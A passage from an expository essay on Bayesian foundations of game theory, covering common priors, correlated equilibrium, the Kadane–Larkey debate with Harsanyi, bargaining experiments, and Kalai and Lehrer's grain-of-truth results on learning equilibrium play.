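| An opponent of unknown type | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An ordinary player that insists against a tough opponent is subjectively rational, and also evidence-rational if the prior is the only evidence available. It is not objectively rational, because yielding is the best response to this opponent's actual policy. Over many draws of the opponent's type, however, no other strategy would give it a higher average payoff.

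Harsanyi himself used "objective" for probabilities. He called a probability subjective if it shows in a player's choices, and objective if it is a long-run frequency that an umpire of the game might establish. A Bayesian player acts on a subjective probability of 0.2 exactly as it would on a known frequency of 0.2, and Harsanyi's argument that the game with the draw is equivalent to the original one relies on this.

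That is a reasonable claim about how players choose, but the shared prior of 0.2 can still be wrong. Suppose everyone believes that 20% of players are tough when the true figure is 60%. Ordinary players still yield with probability 0.625, so the true value of q is 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. Insisting is then worth 0.75 and yielding 1.25. This error cannot occur in Harsanyi's model, because the draw follows the prior by definition, but anyone who applies the model to actual negotiators has to check the figure.

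The prior over types also doesn't settle what each type will do. The game with tough players has two more equilibria. In one, player A insists whatever its type, while player B yields if it is ordinary. A then faces q = 0.8 and B faces q = 0, so neither ordinary type wants to change. In the other, A and B swap roles. As in the original game, two ordinary players who each expect the equilibrium that favours them will both insist and get nothing, although they agree about the probability of every type. Equilibrium rules this out by requiring the players' beliefs about each other's strategies to be correct. Harsanyi later debated with Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey whether a player may assume this about its opponent.

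### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann found the usual argument for Nash equilibrium close to circular, because each player has a reason to play its equilibrium strategy only if it expects the other to do the same. He wanted to start instead with Bayesian players who have beliefs about everything, including what the others will do, and see what follows.

Aumann's model is a list of possible *states of the world*. Each state specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including every player's action. The players share a prior over the states, and each has some information about which state is true. A player is rational at a state if its action there maximises its expected payoff given its information. Aumann assumed that every player is rational at every state, which makes the players' rationality *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone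 knows it, and so on.

Aumann proved that the players' actions must then form a *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. There need not be any actual mediator. The proof has three steps:

1. Take all the states in which A insists. A's information may differ among them, but at each one insisting is at least as good for A as yielding, given what A knows there.
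2. Average over these states, weighting them by the prior. Insisting is still at least as good as yielding.
3. A player that knew only that it had been told to insist would therefore have no reason to disobey. The same reasoning applies to every other action and to the other player.

In the insist-or-yield game between two ordinary players, a player insists only if it thinks the opponent is at least as likely to yield as to insist, and yields only if it thinks the opponent is at least as likely to insist as to yield. Each of the two outcomes in which exactly one player insists must therefore be at least as probable as both insisting, and at least as probable as both yielding. So the probability that both insist is at most 1/3.

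Correlated equilibria can be better for the players than Nash equilibria. In Aumann's version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each player gets 4⅔ on average. If a mediator draws one of the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, each with probability 1/3, each player gets 5 on average.

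Aumann had to explain how a player can have a prior probability for an action it is supposed to choose freely. He answered that the model describes the situation as an outside observer sees it. The player's action is part of the state because the other players do not know what it will be. The player learns nothing from its own choice beyond the information that led to it.

### The case for a common prior

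In his introduction, Aumann calls equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view. But he later acknowledges that the common prior in his model does not follow from that view, and he defends it separately.

Aumann first distinguishes probabilities from utilities. Utilities express tastes, and it would be silly to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, but it makes sense to ask how likely something is. People also criticise each other for wishful thinking. Aumann then argues that probabilities should be based on information. People with different information may hold different probabilities, but two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing.

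In the previous section, two players drew different conclusions from the same eight rounds because one of them had mostly dealt with people who yielded. On Aumann's view, that experience explains the difference because it is information the other player lacked. Without that experience, at least one of them would have had no good reason for its starting counts.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi similarly recommended assuming a common prior unless there are special reasons not to, and showed that where one exists it is essentially unique. He later looked for rules that would tell everyone which prior to adopt. *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses* (1983) discusses several, including the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities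 that one has no reason to distinguish.

That principle gives different priors depending on how one lists the possibilities. For example, a player who divides opponents into soft and hard gives soft ones a prior of 1/2, while a player with the same information who divides them into soft, hard and very hard gives soft ones 1/3.

### Objections from Morris and Gul

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision-maker. Aumann's remark about experts partly answers this by showing that some probabilities are better founded than others, which is not true of tastes. But it does not show that the evidence always singles out one probability, and the eight-round record did not single one out.

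Morris also describes an argument from everyday disagreement. It relies on a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* in 1976 (surveyed in Bonanno and Nehring, 1997). If two people have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge between them that they give an event different probabilities. Suppose that two analysts publicly estimate the chance of a merger, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.4. With a common prior, each should infer that the other may have information they lack, and both should revise their estimates until they agree. In practice, people who seem rational listen to each other and still disagree.

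A defender of the common prior can reply that the theorem also requires common knowledge that both analysts are honest and apply Bayes' rule correctly, and that each may doubt this about the other. But the derivation of correlated equilibrium assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, so anyone who explains disagreement by doubts about rationality can no longer rely on that derivation for the same people.

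Another reply is to define information more broadly. Aumann allows it to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup, so almost any difference in belief counts as a difference in information. But the common prior then becomes the belief that two people would have shared before they had any upbringing or genes, and it is hard to see how anyone could have held such a belief.

Faruk Gul's objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) concerns this earlier stage. He considers two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the states and the prior are only a device for writing down the players' current beliefs. The players never held the prior, so Gul concludes that neither the assumption that it is common nor the theorem that depends on it has a clear meaning. On the second, the players held the prior before they learned anything. Gul considers this un-Bayesian, and he finds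 the common prior and the players' beliefs about their own actions problematic on this reading too.

Harsanyi had noticed part of the difficulty. He called it unrealistic to suppose that a player exists for a time without knowing its own type, but accepted the assumption because it turned the situation into a proper game. Reinhard Selten suggested to him that every possible type could instead be a separate player that knows its type from the start, with a lottery then deciding which of these players take part.

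In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) respond to the charge that the assumption is meaningless by characterising versions of it for situations without an earlier stage. Such characterisations rely on the way a common prior constrains present beliefs. If the players share a prior, it cannot be common knowledge that each expects to win a bet between them. This gives the assumption a meaning on Gul's first reading, but does not show that rational players must satisfy it.

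### Players with different priors

Suppose two ordinary players each believe that the other will yield with probability 0.7. Each therefore insists, expecting a payoff of 2.1, and both get nothing. Both are subjectively but not objectively rational, because either would have got 1 by yielding.

This can happen even with a common prior. Suppose a mediator tells A to insist and B to yield with probability 7/17, the reverse with probability 7/17, and both to insist with probability 3/17. A player told to insist believes the other will yield with probability 0.7, so it obeys. A player told to yield knows the other will insist, so it obeys too. Both therefore insist about 18% of the time. No common prior that gives insisting players a belief of 0.7 that the other will yield can make this more frequent.

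Without a common prior there is no such limit. A and B may each be sure from the start that they will insist, and each believe that the other will yield with probability 0.7. Both can then insist every time. Each expects a payoff of 2.1, for a total of 4.2, although their actual payoffs can never add up to more than 4.

Aumann uses a more extreme example to argue for the common prior. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the sensible strategies give one player 1 and the other −1. If the priors may differ, both players can be rational while each expects to win 3. Aumann calls this *subjective correlated equilibrium* and considers it too weak to be very useful, because in a large class of two-player games it allows both players to expect almost their highest possible payoff. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* calls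 a correlated equilibrium "objective" if the players have a common prior. "Objective" here means that all players use the same distribution, which is closer to Gilboa's sense than to Simon's.

Others think Aumann's conclusion goes too far. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that some outcomes are still ruled out when players' priors differ, although people sometimes claim that anything can then happen. For example, tough players insist regardless of what anyone believes. Sharper predictions are a reason to want an assumption to be true, but they aren't evidence that it is.

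A different argument for agreement comes from betting. Before play begins, an outsider could pay B 0.05 for a promise to pay 1 if B yields, and sell that promise to A for 0.65. B does not expect to pay, and A thinks the promise is worth 0.70, so both accept. The outsider makes 0.60 whether or not B yields. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, propose that rational players should not jointly allow such a sure profit, and find that this condition supports correlated equilibrium with a weaker assumption about priors than Aumann's. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* uses the same approach to reconcile Harsanyi's equilibrium with subjective probabilities.

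The argument is weaker than the one about a single person's credences. Someone who pays $105 for tickets that return $100 can see that they are bound to lose. A and B lose 0.60 between them, but each thinks it has made a good bet, and one of them will be right. If B gains, it has no obvious reason to care that the two of them together have lost money.

The dispute may matter less than it seems for a single encounter. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, considers models in which the players' priors differ but rule out the same possibilities. He shows that for any such model and any finite number of orders of belief, some model with a common prior gives the players the same beliefs up to that order. So if two players both insist in one encounter, each with a belief of 0.7, an observer cannot tell from those beliefs whether their priors differ or they share a prior and were unlucky.

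## Should beliefs about an opponent rest on the assumption that it is rational?

A player may believe that its opponent will yield with probability 0.7 because it has watched the opponent before, heard about it from others, or considered what a rational opponent would do. In 1982 *Management Science* published a dispute over whether this last method has any special authority. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey of Carnegie-Mellon University thought that it had none, and Harsanyi disagreed.

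### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, asked what happens to game theory if probabilities are a player's own degrees of belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi later summarised their argument. Its premises, as Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, gives them, are roughly these:

1. A rational player maximises expected utility, given its probabilities for the other players' moves.
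2. No standard of Bayesian rationality specifies how the player should arrive at those probabilities.
3. Whether the other players are rational, and whether they think the player is, are empirical questions, just like the question of what they want and believe.
4. The player should use all the empirical information it has about how the others have behaved and are likely to behave.

Kadane and Larkey concluded that rational players can satisfy all of this without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other solution that game theorists have proposed.

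They also thought that some standard distinctions matter less on this view, such as the one between zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and other games. The insist-or-yield game suggests why. The player should insist if 3q > 1 + q, so the opponent's payoffs matter only as evidence about q. The distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more, because earlier rounds also provide evidence about q.

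Kadane and Larkey wanted to separate theories of how people should play from theories of how they do play. A player needs advice about its own play and a forecast of its opponent's. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) reports that Kadane and Larkey recommended that economists look to fields such as cognitive psychology for the forecast.

Harsanyi replied in the same issue with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He wrote that game theory's solution concepts are meant to define rational action in games where all players expect each other to act rationally. A player who rejects these concepts, he argued, ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In his view, game theory should provide players with a rational way to choose their subjective probabilities. He added that it can help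 them form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

Kadane and Larkey published a reply, Harsanyi a rejoinder, and in 1983 Kadane and Larkey returned to the subject in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*. Their premises already allow an answer to the charge of wasted information. By the fourth premise, a player who knows that the opponent is rational should use that knowledge. The third premise rules out only taking the opponent's rationality for granted. The remaining dispute is over how much the player can infer about q from the fact that everyone is rational.

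### What bargainers' expectations depend on

The economists Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker joined the dispute in 1983 with *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, which briefly discusses empirical results. They had run an experiment on whether the payoffs and the available moves determine what bargainers expect of each other. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes that experiment and three earlier ones that prompted it.

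In each experiment, two people bargained over lottery tickets. Someone who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a cash prize, and the two people's prizes could differ in size. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning a utility of 0, a bargainer's expected utility equals their share of the tickets, however large the prize is. So according to the standard theories, it should make no difference whether bargainers know each other's prizes.

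What bargainers knew about the prizes made a large difference. In the first experiment, which Roth and Michael Malouf reported in 1979, people who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets, which brought their expected winnings closer together. In the second experiment, the prizes were stated in chips. Bargainers still split the tickets about equally when they knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth in money. In the third, one prize was $20 and the other $5, and the outcome depended mainly on whether the person with the $5 prize knew both. Roth and Schoumaker suspected that this knowledge changed what people thought their opponents would accept.

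They tested the idea by changing the expectations directly. Thirty students were split into three groups of ten. Half of each group had a $40 prize and half a $10 prize, and everyone played 25 rounds against someone with the other prize. In each round, both bargainers demanded a share of the tickets. If the demands added up to more than 100%, each bargainer could repeat their demand or accept the other's offer. If both repeated their demands, both got nothing, as when both sides insist in the insist-or-yield game.

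In two groups, the opponent in the first 15 rounds was a computer, though the students thought it was a person. One program promoted a division of 20% for the $40 player and 80% for the $10 player, which gives both players expected winnings of $8. Against a $40 player, it demanded between 75% and 80% and never conceded. Against a $10 player, it demanded only 20% to 25% and accepted any offer of at least 20%. The program in the second group promoted an equal split. Members of the third group, the control, played each other from the start.

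From round 16 everyone played against members of their own group, and could see how their opponent had fared in rounds 11 to 15. If only the payoffs and the available moves mattered, the groups should now have become more alike. But Roth and Schoumaker found no significant change over the last ten rounds, and the groups stayed far apart:

| Group | $40 player's average share | $10 player's average share | Failed talks, out of 50 |
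|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 27.3% | 69.5% | 9 |
| Control | 43.2% | 55.7% | 15 |
| 50–50 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 9 |

(The shares are averages over successful talks. They add up to less than 100% because some pairs left tickets unclaimed.)

Harsanyi had earlier proposed a rule for such conflicts, taken from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. A bargainer's *risk limit* is how likely the opponent can be to hold out before the bargainer would rather concede. The bargainer with the lower limit should concede. Suppose the $40 player demands 50% and the $10 player demands 80%. The $40 player can accept a sure 0.2 or try for 0.5, so its risk limit is 0.6. The $10 player can accept a sure 0.5 or try for 0.8, so its limit is only 0.375. By Harsanyi's rule, the $10 player should concede, and both players should expect this.

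In the 20–80 group, the $40 player usually ended up with less. Only 5 of the group's 41 agreements were equal splits, and in the other 36 the $40 player got at most 35%. After 15 rounds against the program, the $40 players had reason to think that their opponents would not back down, and the $10 players had reason to think that theirs would.

The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and each pair meeting twice. Harsanyi could also point out that he was describing fully rational bargainers, and that Roth and Schoumaker describe the outcomes as equilibria in which people's expectations prove correct. But there was more than one such equilibrium, and which one a group reached depended on its members' past experience. Someone who joined the 20–80 group with a $40 prize could not have worked out from the payoffs how its $10 players would behave.

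The control group came closer to an equal split than to 20–80. Roth and Schoumaker think its members brought broadly similar expectations from earlier experience. A theory of bargaining may therefore have to take some expectations from observation, and these may differ between cultures.

### Priors that come from the players' choices

Another criticism of Harsanyi's side concerns deliberation. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, Spohn (1982) starts from the orthodox Bayesian view that rational choice is subjectively rational choice, and complains that, by that standard, game theory is confused about which concept of rationality it needs.

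Larrouy and Lecouteux identify a problem in the models that followed Aumann (1987). A theorist can take any equilibrium of the right kind and construct a prior under which each player's part in it maximises expected utility. But this prior is derived from the players' choices, so a player who has not yet chosen can't use it to decide. Levi called deliberation on such a model "vacuous". In *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, Lecouteux (2018) concludes that the theorists are Bayesian but the players are simply committed to playing an equilibrium. Aumann's defence, that his model describes the situation as an outside observer sees it, makes the model coherent but still leaves the player without advice.

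Larrouy and Lecouteux therefore follow Kadane and Larkey's suggestion and turn to psychology. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *simulation theory*, people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place. In the insist-or-yield game, the player might suppose that the opponent expects it to insist. The player then imagines being in the opponent's position, finds that it would yield, and so predicts that the opponent will yield.

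The prediction's accuracy depends on the player's assumptions about the opponent. If the player had assumed that the opponent expects it to yield, it would have predicted that the opponent would insist. The player may also be wrong about how the opponent decides. An opponent that always picks the action with the best worst-case outcome will yield in this game, whatever it expects the player to do. Experiments have found that people's predictions of others are biased towards their own point of view, so errors of this kind are probably common.

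### Mariotti's objection

Both sides in 1982 assumed that a player can have subjective probabilities for an opponent's moves. The usual justification is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It shows that if a person's choices between uncertain acts satisfy certain axioms, those choices maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. In Savage's theory the uncertainty is about *states of nature*, such as the weather. In game theory, a player has to treat the opponent's acts as states of nature while also recognising, as Sugden observes, that the opponent is rational in the same sense as the player.

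Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, argues that beliefs about an opponent cannot consistently rest on the assumption that it is rational. He finds that two of the less controversial axioms of Bayesian rationality, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory, and he attributes the conflict to the framework of states and acts itself.

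A guessing game shows how ordering can fail. Ordering requires, among other things, that preferences be transitive. Suppose that the player chooses A, B or C and that the opponent, without seeing the choice, tries to guess it. The opponent gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent guesses A | Opponent guesses B | Opponent guesses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
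| **Player chooses B** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Player chooses C** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that only A and B are available and the opponent knows this. A rational opponent will not guess C. Whether it guesses A or B, the player does better with A, so the player chooses A. The same reasoning leads to B if only B and C are available, and to C if only A and C are available. The player therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

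A Bayesian can reply that these are three different games, and that in each the player maximises expected utility given different probabilities for the opponent's guesses. That seems correct, but it gives up part of Savage's argument. Savage derives probabilities from many choices between acts, assuming that the person's beliefs about the states stay the same throughout. Here, changing the options also changes what the opponent is likely to do. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, agree that the standard construction of subjective probability does not apply to an adversary's choices, and offer a different construction with its own axioms. A less formal way around the problem is to offer the player a small side bet on the opponent's move without telling the opponent, who then has no reason to act differently.

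So the objection shows that citing Savage's theorem is not enough to prove that a rational player must assign a probability to an opponent's yielding, though it doesn't show that assigning one is wrong. This affects Kadane and Larkey as much as Harsanyi. Mariotti (1997), in *Decisions in games*, goes further and maintains that there are other foundations for game theory at least as convincing as the Bayesian one.

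### Adversarial risk analysis

Kadane and Larkey left open how a player should arrive at q. *Adversarial risk analysis*, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks presented in 2009, is a method for doing this without computing an equilibrium. It is typically applied to a defender who must protect something from an attacker. The defender models the attacker's decision problem and assigns probability distributions to the attacker's unknown utilities and beliefs. For each possible combination of utilities and beliefs, the defender works out the attacker's best action. The forecast probability of an action is the total probability of the combinations in which it is best. The defender then uses this forecast to maximise its own expected utility.

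Suppose that in the insist-or-yield game the player gives a probability of 0.2 to its opponent's being tough, with another deal that makes insisting best whatever happens. An ordinary opponent yields if it thinks the player will yield with a probability below 1/2. The player has no idea what the opponent thinks about this, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then

q = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

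and the player should yield, for 1.4 instead of 1.2. The symmetric equilibrium with the same share of tough players had q = 1/2. The two figures differ because in equilibrium the opponent's belief about the player must be correct, whereas here the player only needs an opinion about what that belief is.

Harsanyi's complaint still has some force, because the answer depends heavily on the player's opinion about the opponent's figure. If the player thought that figure lay between 0 and 0.6, with all values again equally likely, q would be 0.8 × 5/6, or about 0.67, and the player should insist. The player could try to improve the estimate by modelling how the opponent models the player, but it would then need an opinion about the beliefs one level further up, and at some point it has to stop and make a judgement. The method has the advantage of making that judgement explicit, so that others can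 challenge it and use evidence to correct it.

The calculation above also assumes that the opponent maximises expected utility. The method doesn't require this, since a player can give some probability to the opponent deciding in another way, such as by repeating its last move.

### Known payoffs or a known record

Harsanyi's case is strongest when the player knows the opponent's payoffs and knows that the opponent is rational. If the player is certain that the opponent is tough and maximises expected utility, it must also be certain that the opponent will insist, so only one value of q is consistent with those two beliefs.

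The opponent's beliefs about the player can matter too. Suppose the player is tough, the opponent is ordinary, and each knows the other's payoffs. An opponent that expects the player to act rationally expects it to insist, and therefore yields. Someone offers the player 2.8 to give up its place in the talks. If the player sets q at 1/2 because it has no record of the opponent, insisting seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, and it takes the offer. If it reasons from the opponent's rationality, it expects the opponent to yield, so insisting is worth 3 and it refuses the offer. Kadane and Larkey have to concede that a player can know a good deal about an opponent it has never seen move.

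Harsanyi has to concede that assuming rationality often isn't enough. If both players are ordinary, the opponent can reasonably expect the player either to insist or to yield, so q can be anything from 0 to 1 even if everyone knows that everyone is rational. A theory that must treat identical players alike will select the equilibrium in which both randomise, but that equilibrium gives the player no reason to prefer either action. In Roth and Schoumaker's groups, experience determined what the players expected of each other.

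Now suppose the opponent's aims are unknown, but it has yielded in 30 of 40 earlier rounds. Starting the count for each action at 1 puts the probability that it yields at q = 31/42, or about 0.74. Insisting is then worth about 2.21 and yielding 1.74, so the player should insist. The player can't compute an equilibrium without the opponent's payoffs. Being told that the opponent is rational would hardly help, because any sequence of moves is rational under some combination of payoffs and beliefs. Harsanyi could start from a prior over the opponent's possible types, but the prediction would still depend mostly on the record of earlier rounds.

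The record is less useful when the game changes, as with the two-counter program. Suppose each side again loses 2 when talks fail, which raises the threshold for insisting to 3/4. If the opponent yields out of habit, q is still about 0.74, and the player does slightly better by yielding, with an expected payoff of 1.74 against 1.69 for insisting. If the opponent yields because it wants to avoid failed talks, it will probably yield more often now that the loss is larger, and the player should insist. The 40 rounds are compatible with both explanations, so Kadane and Larkey's player also needs a view about what the opponent wants and whether it acts accordingly.

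## When experience corrects beliefs about an opponent

Forty rounds of play did not show why the opponent yielded. A longer record may help, but only if the player's prior gives some probability to what the opponent really does, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a credence of zero. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give a condition on priors that is sufficient for players to learn to predict each other's play.

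In their setting, the same players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees all past moves, and follows the policy that is best given its beliefs about the others. It does not need to know the others' payoffs or believe that they are rational. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the policies they actually follow, they eventually predict each other accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Players who learn only from observation, as Kadane and Larkey recommended, may therefore eventually reach the kind of equilibrium play that Harsanyi thought they should start with.

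### A grain of truth

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to give the opponent's actual policy any positive prior probability. Kalai and Lehrer call this a *grain of truth*. The player who thought its opponent was either soft or hard, with a prior of 0.5 for each, has a grain of truth if the opponent is soft. The odds that the opponent is soft quadruple each time it yields and fall to a quarter each time it insists. A soft opponent yields in about eight rounds out of ten, so ten typical rounds bring the odds to 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The player then assigns yielding a probability within 0.001 of the true 0.8.

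The general argument works for any countable list of hypotheses, including policies that change as the opponent learns. Let μ(h) be the true probability of a history *h*, and P(h) the probability that the player gave it in advance. P is a weighted average over the player's hypotheses, and the true one has some weight *w*, so

P(h) ≥ w · μ(h) for every history h.

The rest takes three steps:

1. P(h) is the product of the player's predictions for each round, and μ(h) is the product of the true probabilities.
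2. Whenever a prediction differs from the true probability, the logarithm of the ratio μ(h)/P(h) grows on average.
3. The ratio can never exceed 1/w, so the player cannot go on making large errors forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on a player's total prediction error that is proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior probability the player gives to the opponent's true policy. Suppose w is 0.01 and the true policy yields with probability 0.8 in each round. We can compare the probability of the opponent's actions under the true policy with the probability the player gave them, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. Each round in which the player predicts 0.5 adds about 0.19 to this logarithm on average. The logarithm cannot exceed ln 100, or about 4.6, so the player can expect to make errors this large in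 at most about 24 rounds.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only a weaker condition, *absolute continuity*. Any event that has positive probability under the players' actual policies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, consider the condition innocuous in finitely repeated games, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. In infinite games the condition is stronger, because it also covers events that depend on the whole infinite course of play and that nobody could observe in finite time.

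For example, suppose the opponent yields with probability 0.3 in each round, but the player is certain that the probability is 0.4. The player gives every finite record a positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies, but its prediction stays at 0.4 forever. The opponent will almost surely yield in 30% of rounds in the long run, and the player gives that outcome a probability of zero.

A player can learn to predict an opponent's next move without absolute continuity. The counting procedure spreads its prior over all values of q between 0 and 1, so it too gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 30%. Its prediction still approaches 0.3 because the prior gives positive probability to every small interval around that value.

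### Moves that nobody tries

Once a player's predictions are nearly right, its policy is nearly the best reply to what it will actually observe. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that play eventually resembles that of an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's expected utility is within a small amount ε of the best it could achieve against the others' policies. The theorem concerns the play, not the policies themselves, because players can check only their predictions about moves that somebody makes.

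Suppose the player yields in every round and the opponent insists. The player gets 1 each time and believes that the opponent would insist whatever the player did. In fact, if the player insisted once, the opponent would expect it to keep insisting and would yield in every later round. The player is wrong about its opponent, but all of its predictions have come true because it has never insisted.

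The mistake more than halves the player's total payoff. If the player values each round at 80% of the one before, yielding forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. Insisting forever would bring 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, which is worth 12 at the same discount.

Kalai and Lehrer call such a situation a *subjective equilibrium*. Each player's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the players observe, but they may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody has tried. The player here is subjectively rational, and nothing it has observed contradicts its belief, but it is not objectively rational because yielding forever is not the best response to the opponent's actual policy.

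The play still matches a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent really had a policy of insisting no matter what happened, both players would make the same moves as before, and each would be making a best response.

A grain of truth does not prevent this. Suppose the player gives a credence of 0.1 to the opponent's actual policy and 0.9 to a policy of always insisting. Both hypotheses predict the same moves as long as the player yields, so the credences never change. Insisting once to find out would lower the player's payoff by 1. If the opponent gave way in the next round, the player would still cautiously yield in that round, because it would not see the opponent's move until after making its own. It would gain 1 in that round and 2 in every later round, a total of 7.2 after discounting. With a credence of 0.1, the expected gain is 0.72, which is less than the loss of 1, so the player never insists.

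Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe this as the main obstacle to proving that Bayesian players converge in general games: they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. Differences between priors can matter too. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, report a result of Dekel and co-authors from 2004 that, under certain conditions, learning without a common prior may end in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. (Self-confirming equilibrium is a closely related notion, in which experience likewise never contradicts the players' false beliefs.)

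### When the opponent is learning too

It is harder to choose a prior that gives some probability to the opponent's true strategy when the opponent is also a Bayesian learning about the player. Suppose each of two players thinks the other is either soft or hard, with a prior of 0.5 for each, and yields when indifferent. Each will then insist only if it has seen the other yield more often than insist. Both yield in the first round, which raises each player's predicted probability that the other will yield to 0.68, so both insist in the second and get nothing. Their predictions return to 0.5, and both yield in the third.

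The pattern repeats forever, with an average payoff of 1 per round. In every even-numbered round, each player expects the other to yield with probability 0.68, but both insist. Neither player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, because each considers only soft and hard opponents, who ignore past play, while both players actually respond to it.

Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing policy to the list of hypotheses doesn't fix the problem, because the addition can change how the players act. If player A adds B's actual rule and learns that B follows it, A will see that B yields every time to someone who always insists, and will start to insist every time. A then no longer follows the rule that B would have needed to add. If B adds A's new policy instead, B's best reply may change, which would make A's list out of date again. The players need a set of policies that already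 contains the best replies to beliefs over that set.

Wyeth and colleagues recount Kalai and Lehrer's example of a small set of this kind, which uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each policy in the set cooperates until either a chosen round arrives or one of the players defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no chosen round, so it defects only after the other player does. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 20 may do best to start in round 19, and that policy is in the set. After the first defection, every policy in the set defects forever, so the best reply is to do the same.

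John Nachbar examined richer sets in 1997 and 2005, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a related result in 2001. Albrecht and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, in certain games and under certain conditions, players cannot both predict each other correctly and play optimally given their beliefs.

The conflict is clear in a game where one player wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ. If each player could foresee the other's next move with certainty, the first would choose the move that matches and the second the move that doesn't. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them has either predicted wrongly or failed to play the best reply. Nachbar showed that in many games, when each player's beliefs let them learn to predict a varied set of policies, the best replies to those beliefs lie outside the set that the other player can learn.

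Both players might avoid this problem by choosing each move with probability 1/2, since each can then correctly predict the other's probabilities. But each is then indifferent between the moves, as in the random equilibrium of the insist-or-yield game, and has no reason to choose exactly those probabilities.

Foster and Young gave each player slightly different payoffs that the other does not know, which makes this escape harder. The probabilities that keep a player indifferent now depend on those payoffs, and a rational player will rarely be exactly indifferent. They showed that in some games of this kind rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Harsanyi's explanation of random play doesn't help, because it concerns a population of opponents, and here the player faces the same opponent in every round.

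### Policies that can consult an oracle

These results do not rule out every large set of policies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether some program will yield with probability above 1/2 after a given history. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, in which case it may answer at random.

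A reflective oracle's random answers avoid a familiar contradiction. If a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to yield than to insist, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests, any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle instead answers yes half of the time, so the program yields with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle can also break ties between equally good actions, which lets players in the matching game randomise with the right probabilities even though their beliefs give them no reason to.

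The resulting set contains every computable policy and best replies to a wide range of priors over the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the case Kalai and Lehrer posed, because it concentrated on players who do not know the game. They prove that, for any ε, Bayesian players in a known repeated game will almost surely reach a time after which their play looks like that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

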